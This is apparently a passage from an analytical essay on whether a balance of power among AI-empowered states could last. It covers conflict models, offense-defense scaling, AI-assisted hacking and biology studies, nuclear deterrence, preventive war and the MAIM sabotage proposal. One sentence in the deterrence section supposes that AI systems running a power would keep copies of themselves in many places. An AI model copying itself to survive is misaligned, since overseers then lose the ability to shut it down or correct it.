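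Weak powers do better in an earlier model of Hirshleifer's. In the version that Caruso works through, the two sides fight over their combined output rather than over the resources that produce it, and *m* is 1. If they have 60 and 40 units, each puts 25 into fighting. They produce 35 and 15, and the fighting divides the total of 50 equally. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it gives up less by neglecting production and has more to take. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Incomes are equal until one side has more than three times the resources of the other. Beyond that, the fighting only narrows the gap. With 90 units against 10, the incomes are about 47 and 22.

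The two models differ in what the winner gets. In the earlier model, a power that loses a round starts the next with its factories and land intact, so losses don't accumulate. A balance among AI-run economies would be more likely to last if attackers could steal goods or disrupt trade but could not capture data centers and robots in working order.

Kevin Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, agreed that violent anarchy is fragile but objected that Hirshleifer had left out peaceful anarchy. He argued that because fighting is expensive, rivals have a reason to agree on rules and submit to arbitrators even when nobody can force them to. Medieval merchants, for example, ran their own courts. When a fish dealer named John of Homing sold barrels of herring mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish, he made up the loss because other merchants would otherwise have stopped dealing with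 him. The threat of lost trade works against somebody who needs customers. It would be weak against a power whose automated economy could manage without trade, and weaker still against one that could take what others refused to sell.

### More weapons can help attackers, then defenders

In the models so far, decisiveness and the defender's advantage are fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between offense and defense can change simply because both sides invest more. In the cases they examine, rising investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

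Suppose an invader could cross a border at ten places, each with room for ten brigades, and loses two brigades for every one it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

| Brigades on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Attacking brigades that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 |
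| 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 |

When both sides have few forces, growth lets the attacker send more through gaps in the defense. As forces keep growing, the defender can fill those gaps. With 50 brigades, the attacker can still put only ten at any crossing, and the five defending brigades there can destroy them all. France left a gap when it did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the expense, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940.

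With software flaws, too, the attacker's advantage can grow and then shrink as both sides get better at finding them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender search for them independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the attacker can again expect only 9, because the defender has repaired most of the flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the attacker can expect fewer than in these examples.

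However, an attacker may need only one flaw. Even if each side finds 99 of the 100, the attacker can expect to have found about one that the defender missed. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that repairs take effect at once. In practice, a hospital may run unrepaired software for months after a repair is available. Growth may therefore begin to help defenders long before they are safe.

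The pattern requires that there be a limited number of places to defend and that the defender have the advantage wherever both sides have invested as much as is useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions but that defense against drone swarms may. They expect AI and robotics to act like larger budgets, since both sides will have more weapons and find more flaws.

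### Cyberattacks, drones and pathogens

A software contest illustrates the defender's half of this model. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA held in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. No opponent was trying to exploit the flaws first, so the contest measured how well AI could find and repair flaws, not whether it could do so before an attacker used them.

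The browser maker Mozilla had two Anthropic models search Firefox for flaws in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22, and an early version of Claude Mythos found 271 more. Mozilla repaired them and suggested that defenders might finally be able to win decisively. But the first search had left many flaws that an attacker with the better model could have found. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders who get a new model first have roughly that long to make repairs.

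Attacks on real organizations are a better test of AI hacking than most laboratory tests, which use simulated networks where nobody is trying to detect the intruder and throw it out. Those laboratory tests show what a model can do once defenders have failed to notice it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, but the group succeeded in only a few cases.

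It is also unclear whether easy cyberattacks would help the leader or weaker powers. A leader might use them to cripple a rival's AI development. But Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Erik Gartzke's argument that strong cyber offense can support defense elsewhere, for instance if a small state could disrupt an invader's supplies. Stealing a leader's models would also help followers catch up.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones against determined defenders. They watch the front so closely with small drones that troops and vehicles risk attack whenever they gather or move, which makes it hard to concentrate forces for a breakthrough. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. The front looks like the later stage of the invasion model, in which the defender covers every crossing. Coverage was much thinner far from the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks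 and attacked bombers at air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers away. People still steered most drones in this war, so it is better evidence of what large numbers of cheap machines can do than of the effect of AI.

The biological evidence comes mostly from tests with no defenders. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% of questions about laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. But a trial published in 2026 found no clear benefit from AI when novices did laboratory work themselves. It gave 153 novices several weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance.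 The trial took place in mid-2025, and current models are much more capable.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025) did include a defense. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA might not recognize them. Many designs got past the software. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A real attacker might then redesign the proteins to evade the updated software, but the researchers did not try this.

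Biology may also lack the defensive saturation that helps in the other two cases. An army can cover ten crossings, but a contagious disease can start an outbreak by infecting just one unprotected person. Defenders would have to slow its spread with measures such as masks, clean air and rapid vaccination.

A balance could last indefinitely only if defenders kept whatever advantage they had as weapons changed. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, notes that the advantages of castles and trenches were temporary. If a strong advantage for defenders did last until technological maturity, even weak powers could hold what they had, so the initial division of resources would matter enormously.

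### When anyone can destroy but nobody can conquer

An attacker might kill much of a rival's population with a new pathogen, or shut down all its power plants, without gaining any control over its territory. Advances that enable such attacks could make destruction easier without making conquest easier.

A world in which no power can conquer the others but any of them can devastate the rest is stable only in the sense that no power will come to rule the others. It may not be peaceful, and its members may not survive. Mutual fear might restrain the powers, as it has restrained states with nuclear weapons, but accidents and misjudgments could still happen. If each of three powers had a 0.1% chance a year of starting a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be about 26%.

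The danger is far greater if individuals can do the same. If a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63% in the first year. A threat of retaliation would do little to stop people who were willing to die.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses this possibility to make a case for central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. He defines devastation as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting global output by more than half for over a decade. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew in advance that they would. If a determined person could have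 made one from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have lasted long.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that those governments strongly disapprove of, nobody can reliably solve the most serious coordination problems between states, and some people would act destructively even if it greatly harmed them. Very effective policing would address the danger from individuals, and strong global governance would address the danger from states. Bostrom presents the hypothesis as a reason to develop these capacities, but not as proof that the world should adopt them now.

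Some people doubt that defense would fall so far behind. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a drastic shift toward attackers with predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. High oil prices encouraged people to drill more and find substitutes, and worse attacks should likewise encourage spending on defense. This is good reason to expect the balance to recover from gradual changes. But oil prices rose over years, and a pathogen could spread around the world in weeks. Governments can prepare by developing defenses before the weapons they protect against, which Bostrom also favors.

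Another objection is that a central authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself become a tyranny with no rival to oppose it. How much this counts against central control depends on the period considered. Suppose control cut the yearly risk of devastation from 0.3% to 0.03% but carried a one-time 20% chance of permanent tyranny at the start. Over a century, the chance of either disaster would be about 22% with control and 26% without it. Over a thousand years, it would be 41% with control and 95% without it. Someone who thought permanent tyranny worse than devastation might still reject central control. The comparison also assumes that the risks in a balance would never fall.

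The powers in a balance could also leave the semi-anarchic condition while remaining separate. Each has a strong interest in stopping its own citizens from building a weapon that could kill everyone, and AI would make it easier to monitor laboratories and orders for dangerous materials. Three powers that policed their own territory well might be almost as safe from individuals as a world government would be. But if one of them was careless, or secretly kept such weapons for itself, the others would be exposed however well they policed their own people, so the powers would need some way to inspect one another.

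## Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

Nuclear weapons already allow several states to destroy rivals they could not conquer. But they deter a surprise attack only if enough of them would survive it. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which both can do so "no matter who strikes first". The ability to retaliate after a surprise attack is called a second-strike capability, and a state without it has a strong reason to shoot first in a crisis.

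### How a weak state deters a strong one

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and its economy is roughly a thousandth the size of theirs combined. Before 1945, a state so outmatched would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. James Fearon argues that North Korea no longer needs one, because its missiles can reach an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. He makes this case in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

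Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, and it probably cares more about its own survival than its rival cares about overthrowing it.

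Second-strike capability is the main thing that now stops a much stronger power from conquering its rivals. It doesn't prevent every attack. India carried out airstrikes deep inside nuclear-armed Pakistan during a conflict of several days in May 2025, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. It also doesn't stop a rival from growing richer, or protect the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

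In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined whether AI could remove the protection that nuclear deterrence provides. They describe three ways an attacker could use AI to do this: destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the command networks that order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

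### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each enemy launcher, and each attempt is independent of the others. The attacker then has a 90% chance of destroying all 10 launchers in an arsenal of 10 (0.99^10), but only a 13% chance of destroying all 200 in an arsenal of 200.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All 10 destroyed | All 200 destroyed | Average number of the 200 that survive |
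|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | effectively 0 | 20 |
| 99% | 90% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

Whether these odds would tempt anyone depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition. If a strike costs *I*, succeeds completely with probability π and otherwise brings retaliation that does damage *D*, it pays only when the prize is worth more than

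(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If the attacker loses nothing from the strike itself, a 90% chance of success makes striking worthwhile when the prize is worth more than one-ninth of the damage the attacker would suffer if the strike failed. With a 13% chance, the prize would have to be worth about six and a half times that damage. The formula assumes that waiting is safe, so an attacker that expected its rival to strike first would accept worse odds.

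It also treats all retaliation as equally bad, which is disputed. Many academics think that even a few surviving weapons would do enough damage to make a first strike senseless. US policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that destroying most of an enemy's arsenal would therefore still be valuable. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, there is a 98% chance that no more than five survive. That might reassure a reckless leader if the survivors were trucks with one missile each, but a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

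### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To remove a rival's submarines, an attacker would have to find every one at sea, track them all, and sink them within minutes of each other. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but these are now so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI might pick out faint signs of them by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones, and satellites that scan the surface for wakes.

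In 2020, an Australian study described in ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* concluded that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages. More recent work casts doubt on this. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs closer to home and can guard them with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. New sensors should help these defenders first, because a navy can maintain equipment more easily in its own waters than across a hostile ocean. Defenders can also jam an enemy's sensors or deploy decoys. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI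 that processes sounds from listening devices improved detection, and only gradually.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is much more worried. He imagines AI making satellites so cheap that a leading power could watch every ocean with radar and lasers, then send underwater drones to follow any submarines it found. He says some lasers could detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Sanchez examined space-based sensors and found no such threat in the coming decades, so Pimpale's scenario is doubtful with foreseeable technology. But forecasts in years assume that research continues at roughly its usual pace. If AI did 20 years of work in two, they would be much less reassuring, particularly to a country whose own AI was too weak to keep up.

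The United States has had such an advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this never made a disarming strike possible. The episode does show that a major power can be slow to fix a weakness in its deterrent.

Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China both use, look easier for AI to find. AI could search the images that intelligence agencies collect but analysts don't have time to examine, and it could be trained on the many pictures of launchers from military parades. Even an imperfect search would help an attacker by reducing the area it had to bombard. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 km/h and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers. If the launcher was last seen 30 minutes before the warheads land, it could be anywhere within 25 kilometers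 of that position, and covering that area takes about 70 warheads. If it was last seen 10 minutes before, about 8 are enough. Against 200 launchers, the total falls from about 14,000 warheads, more than any country has, to about 1,600.

The same calculation shows why simple countermeasures work. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Its owner can also put netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, or build decoys that the attacker has to track and perhaps destroy. AI could make these tricks more convincing. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the work of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who thinks AI might act as a "fog of war machine" that helps the side that is hiding.

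An attacker could avoid much of the search for weapons by striking without warning in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most weapons are then in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations are known, leaving only a handful of submarines to find. An arsenal's peacetime safety therefore depends less on how many launchers it has than on how many are out of port or garrison. Keeping more of them on the move is expensive and makes accidents more likely. An attacker might also have to disarm its victim's allies in the same strike.

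### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defenses have less than half an hour to detect a launch, track what may be hundreds of objects moving at up to 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. If a defense had a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, about five of every hundred would get through, and the chance of stopping all hundred would be 0.6%.

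A defense that would be hopeless against a full attack might still threaten a rival's ability to retaliate if the defender strikes first and only has to stop the warheads that survive. If the strike destroys 99% of the rival's 1,000 warheads and the defense stops 90% of the rest, one warhead gets through on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does.

The usual objection to missile defense is that interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always outpace the side building defenses. He expects AI to cut the leader's costs by automating design, testing and paperwork. If an interceptor then cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

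That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the costs equal. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic on his own evidence. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for 49 to 69% of spending, so eliminating both would make rockets only two to three times cheaper. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since instruments that cost over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Most interceptors in orbit would also be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. If one in 20 were within reach, the leader would have to buy 20 for each one it could use.

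But a rich enough power could afford defenses even if they cost more than the missiles they had to stop. If the leader's income were a hundred times its rival's, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, it could spend $10 million on defense for every $1 million missile and still use a smaller share of its income than its rival did. This weakens Fearon's claim that even massive economic growth would bring no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed state. The claim is true at today's differences in wealth partly because nobody can afford a good enough defense.

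Fearon's best reply is that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive on missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances to coastal targets. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. To be safe, the rival would have to close every route. But hiding bombs would be dangerous, since their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

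### When all the launchers fail together

The figures in the table of launchers hold only if each launcher survives or fails independently. They don't hold if the command network is compromised, because all the launchers depend on it for orders. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50% chance of silencing the whole network for long enough to destroy all 200 launchers, and that otherwise the attacker still has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13% to 57%, even though the attacker's aim is no better. A large arsenal offers little protection against this kind of failure.

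Shared failures can also ruin the attacker's plan. If its tracking software mistakes one decoy for a launcher, it will probably mistake many others too. An attacker that sees a 10% chance of such a flaw can be at most 90% confident of success, even if everything else works.

Nuclear command networks are hard to disable completely. The American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. States can disconnect the most important computers from outside networks and run backups on different software. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network, since an intrusion might look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the hardest of these threats to judge, and suggests it would be most useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons destroyed their targets.

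Some states have prepared for the loss of their government. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander would open if he or she concluded that an attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make the launchers less dependent on a single network.

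A weapon that can fire without an order can also fire by mistake. Leaders may accept that risk if they fear an attack on their command system, or if they want their threats to be more credible. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, expects states that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. If he is right, the weaker powers in a balance would be the most likely to automate.

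### What a superintelligence might find

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligent AI could overcome all these defenses. According to an article in Lawfare, he expects it to locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

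Fearon objects that if we allow AI any ability consistent with the laws of physics, we can imagine endless threats and no response to them. He prefers to ask what AI could not do. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by secretly tossing a coin. Nor could it reliably estimate the chance that an untried strike with thousands of uncertain steps would succeed. Geist goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fearon sees no good defense in only one case, where AI could control the minds of leaders or weapons operators.

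Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh doubt that people can judge such limits at all. They write that a superintelligence would have powers humans have traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues, who quote them, suggest that speculating whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

This is a good reason to distrust confident lists of what superintelligence can't do. The gorillas would not have foreseen rifles because they knew nothing of chemistry. But it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's particular prediction, and it applies best to a contest between a superintelligence and people without one. If the rival's AI were only a few months behind, both sides would be looking for new ways to hide and find nuclear forces, and the attacker would still have to succeed everywhere at once.

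A human leader would also have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would accept this without question, let alone launch hundreds of missiles because of it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1940s, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. These restraints might weaken if AI built a long record of being right about things people could check. A strike might also become easier to justify. Pimpale thinks very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility of attacking mobile launchers with conventional weapons.

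Winter-Levy argues that the survival of deterrence depends mainly on whether AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and would have time to respond. But they might not notice if its intelligence agencies suddenly became much better at interpreting data they already had. The greatest danger to deterrence is therefore probably a large lead that appears quickly and in secret. Second-strike forces will very likely survive if progress is gradual and rivals are only a few months apart. If one power were decades ahead in military technology, nobody could be confident that these forces would survive.

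Deterrence could become more dangerous long before it failed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that states afraid of losing their weapons would move toward hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Pimpale writes that they might instead try to sabotage the leading state's AI.

These pressures come as arms control is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. According to Perry World House, the United States is expanding its missile defenses through a program called Golden Dome, China is building up its nuclear forces, and France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal.

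### Over centuries

Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk never falls toward zero. Part of the risk might fall at technological maturity, because new inventions would no longer upset the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. Either the hiders or the finders could then have a permanent advantage. The risk from accidents and reckless leaders would remain unless the powers found a way to reduce it too.

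A failure of deterrence would not necessarily end the balance. If two of five powers destroyed each other, three would be left, but if there were only three to begin with, the third might dominate the world without having fought anyone.

Deterrence could also fade without a war, if retaliation no longer did enough damage. Suppose 50 warheads survive a first strike and each destroys one industrial site. A power with 100 equally important sites loses half its economy, while a power with 10,000 loses half a percent. A fast-growing economy would also recover sooner, as it would from a break in trade. One that doubled every year could replace the loss of half its output in a year.

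The people in the cities could not be replaced, and a government that cared about them would still have strong reasons to avoid provoking retaliation. A dictator who relied on machines for soldiers and workers might care less about them. If the power were run by AI systems, they could keep copies of themselves in many places and might regard the loss of a few data centers mainly as damage to be repaired.

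The weaker side could respond by building more weapons or by targeting things that are hard to replace, such as the factories that make advanced chips. It could also spread out its own weapons and industry, which would make a disarming strike harder. An attacker would also have to consider any third power. If two equal powers each double their output every year and one loses half of its output, it regains its old output in a year but remains half the size of the other as long as both keep growing at the same rate. A loss that an attacker could repair in a year might therefore still deter it, provided a third power was strong enough to take advantage.

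## Sudden shifts of power and preventive attack

A power that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenseless might attack while it still has a chance of winning. Historians call this preventive war, and A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. But fear of the future doesn't fully explain such a war, because both sides lose something by fighting and so have a reason to make a deal instead.

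### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to find that deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs *c*<sub>A</sub> for A and *c*<sub>B</sub> for B, in the same units. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>.

A prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers peace if its own share is larger than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, which means A's share must be smaller than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs anything, provided that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. In Fearon's example,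 two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

One reason states miss this range is private information. If each state is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence and an effective plan, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast about the plan, and revealing its details might have ruined it.

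Some stakes are also hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which set off the war between France and Prussia in 1870. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If a war would give A's candidate the throne 60% of the time, a lottery with the same odds would offer both sides the same prospects without the fighting. States don't settle the dispute this way because the loser could still go to war.

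That is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. A large advantage from striking first can also cause one. Suppose two equal states would each lose 0.1 by fighting. Normally either would accept just over 0.4 of what they are disputing. But if whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, each needs at least 0.55 to keep the peace, and those shares add up to more than the whole.

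### Why a rising power cannot buy peace

When power is shifting, the rising side would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength. Suppose A is rising relative to B. A would win a war today with probability 0.3, but that probability will soon rise to 0.8 and stay there. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything from then on. B gives 5% of the weight to today and 95% to all later periods together.

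If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If B waits, A will be able to get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so A will accept no less and B can get at most 0.3 later. Even if A gives B everything today, B's total is at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, so B attacks. Both would be better off if B kept 70% forever, since B would get 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it can expect from war, and A would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But B knows that A would demand more as soon as it could.

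| Rise in A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | B's payoff from fighting now | The most B can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.335 | War |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.715 | Peace is possible |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.62 | Peace is possible |

Powell derived the general condition. Let *M*<sub>A</sub> and *M*<sub>B</sub> be what each side can secure today by fighting, *M*′<sub>A</sub> what A will be able to secure later, and δ the weight of the future. The most that A can credibly offer B is everything today and whatever A could not take for itself later, which comes to 1 − δ*M*′<sub>A</sub>. B attacks if *M*<sub>B</sub> is larger than this. Rearranging gives

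δ*M*′<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>A</sub> > 1 − (*M*<sub>A</sub> + *M*<sub>B</sub>).

The left side measures the shift in A's favor, and the right side is what the two powers save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the saving. In the first row of the table, the shift is 0.465 and the saving is 0.2, so war follows.

Speed matters because a slower shift leaves A more time to compensate B. If the period before the shift carried half the weight instead of 5%, B could get as much as 0.65 by waiting, and the shift of 0.5 would no longer necessarily cause war.

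The peaceful rows also assume that A settles for the least it would accept, so that B gets the benefits of avoiding war. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves its rival just enough to keep it from fighting. B would then get only 0.525 by waiting in the second row, and would attack. In the third row, a future war would be so damaging to B that A could demand everything, leaving B with 0.05 from waiting, compared with 0.30 from fighting now. The prospect of a destructive war therefore helps to keep the peace only if the rising side can be made to share the benefits of avoiding it.

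In these examples, B fears the terms it will have to accept later, so it attacks even if it is certain that A will never attack it. Fearon thinks German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when they expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans and weaken Austria-Hungary. He doubts that the fear caused the war by itself, since Germany apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made Germany much more willing to risk war.

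Powell also describes how war can break out when power isn't shifting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If two patient powers together spend 30% of their resources on arms, and a war would destroy only 20%, at least one of them prefers to fight and then enjoy the savings. This is a particular danger for a balance that has to last for centuries. The danger is smaller with several powers, because the winner of a war between two of them would still have to arm against the rest.

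### How AI could shift power

Advanced AI could cause an unusually large and fast shift in power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first power with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be able to disarm everyone else easily. On this view, a lead of a few months could become insurmountable once AI takes over AI research. A rival that believed this would expect its chance of winning a war to fall from perhaps a half to almost nothing within a year or two.

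However, nobody can be sure that a given project will succeed, which weakens the case for attacking it. With war costs of 0.1 each, B attacks in the example above if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than about 0.22. If A's project has a 10% chance of raising it by 0.5, the expected rise is only 0.05, and B would not attack. If the project's chance of success were 50%, the expected rise would be 0.25, and B would attack. The danger may therefore grow as a project looks more likely to succeed, even if the eventual shift is no larger than people had long expected.

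Better information could make war more likely for the same reason. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, and this made it more willing to fight. Inspectors could reassure a state that wrongly believed its rival was months from superintelligence, but if the belief was correct, confirming it could make the state more willing to attack.

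Secrecy can also lead to preventive attack. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses a paper by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a state can deter a rival from building up its power if the state can detect the attempt in time. If it can't, the rival may try to finish in secret, and the state may attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

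### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the balance. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training of its models, hacking its data centers or, as a last resort, bombing them. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from seeking dominance.

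*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

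The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practicing MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They hope MAIM will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can build a system of verified limits, but they don't expect it to bring permanent peace.

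**Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?** Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way, so it might as well try to build it. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise thinks that sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to stop it from racing.

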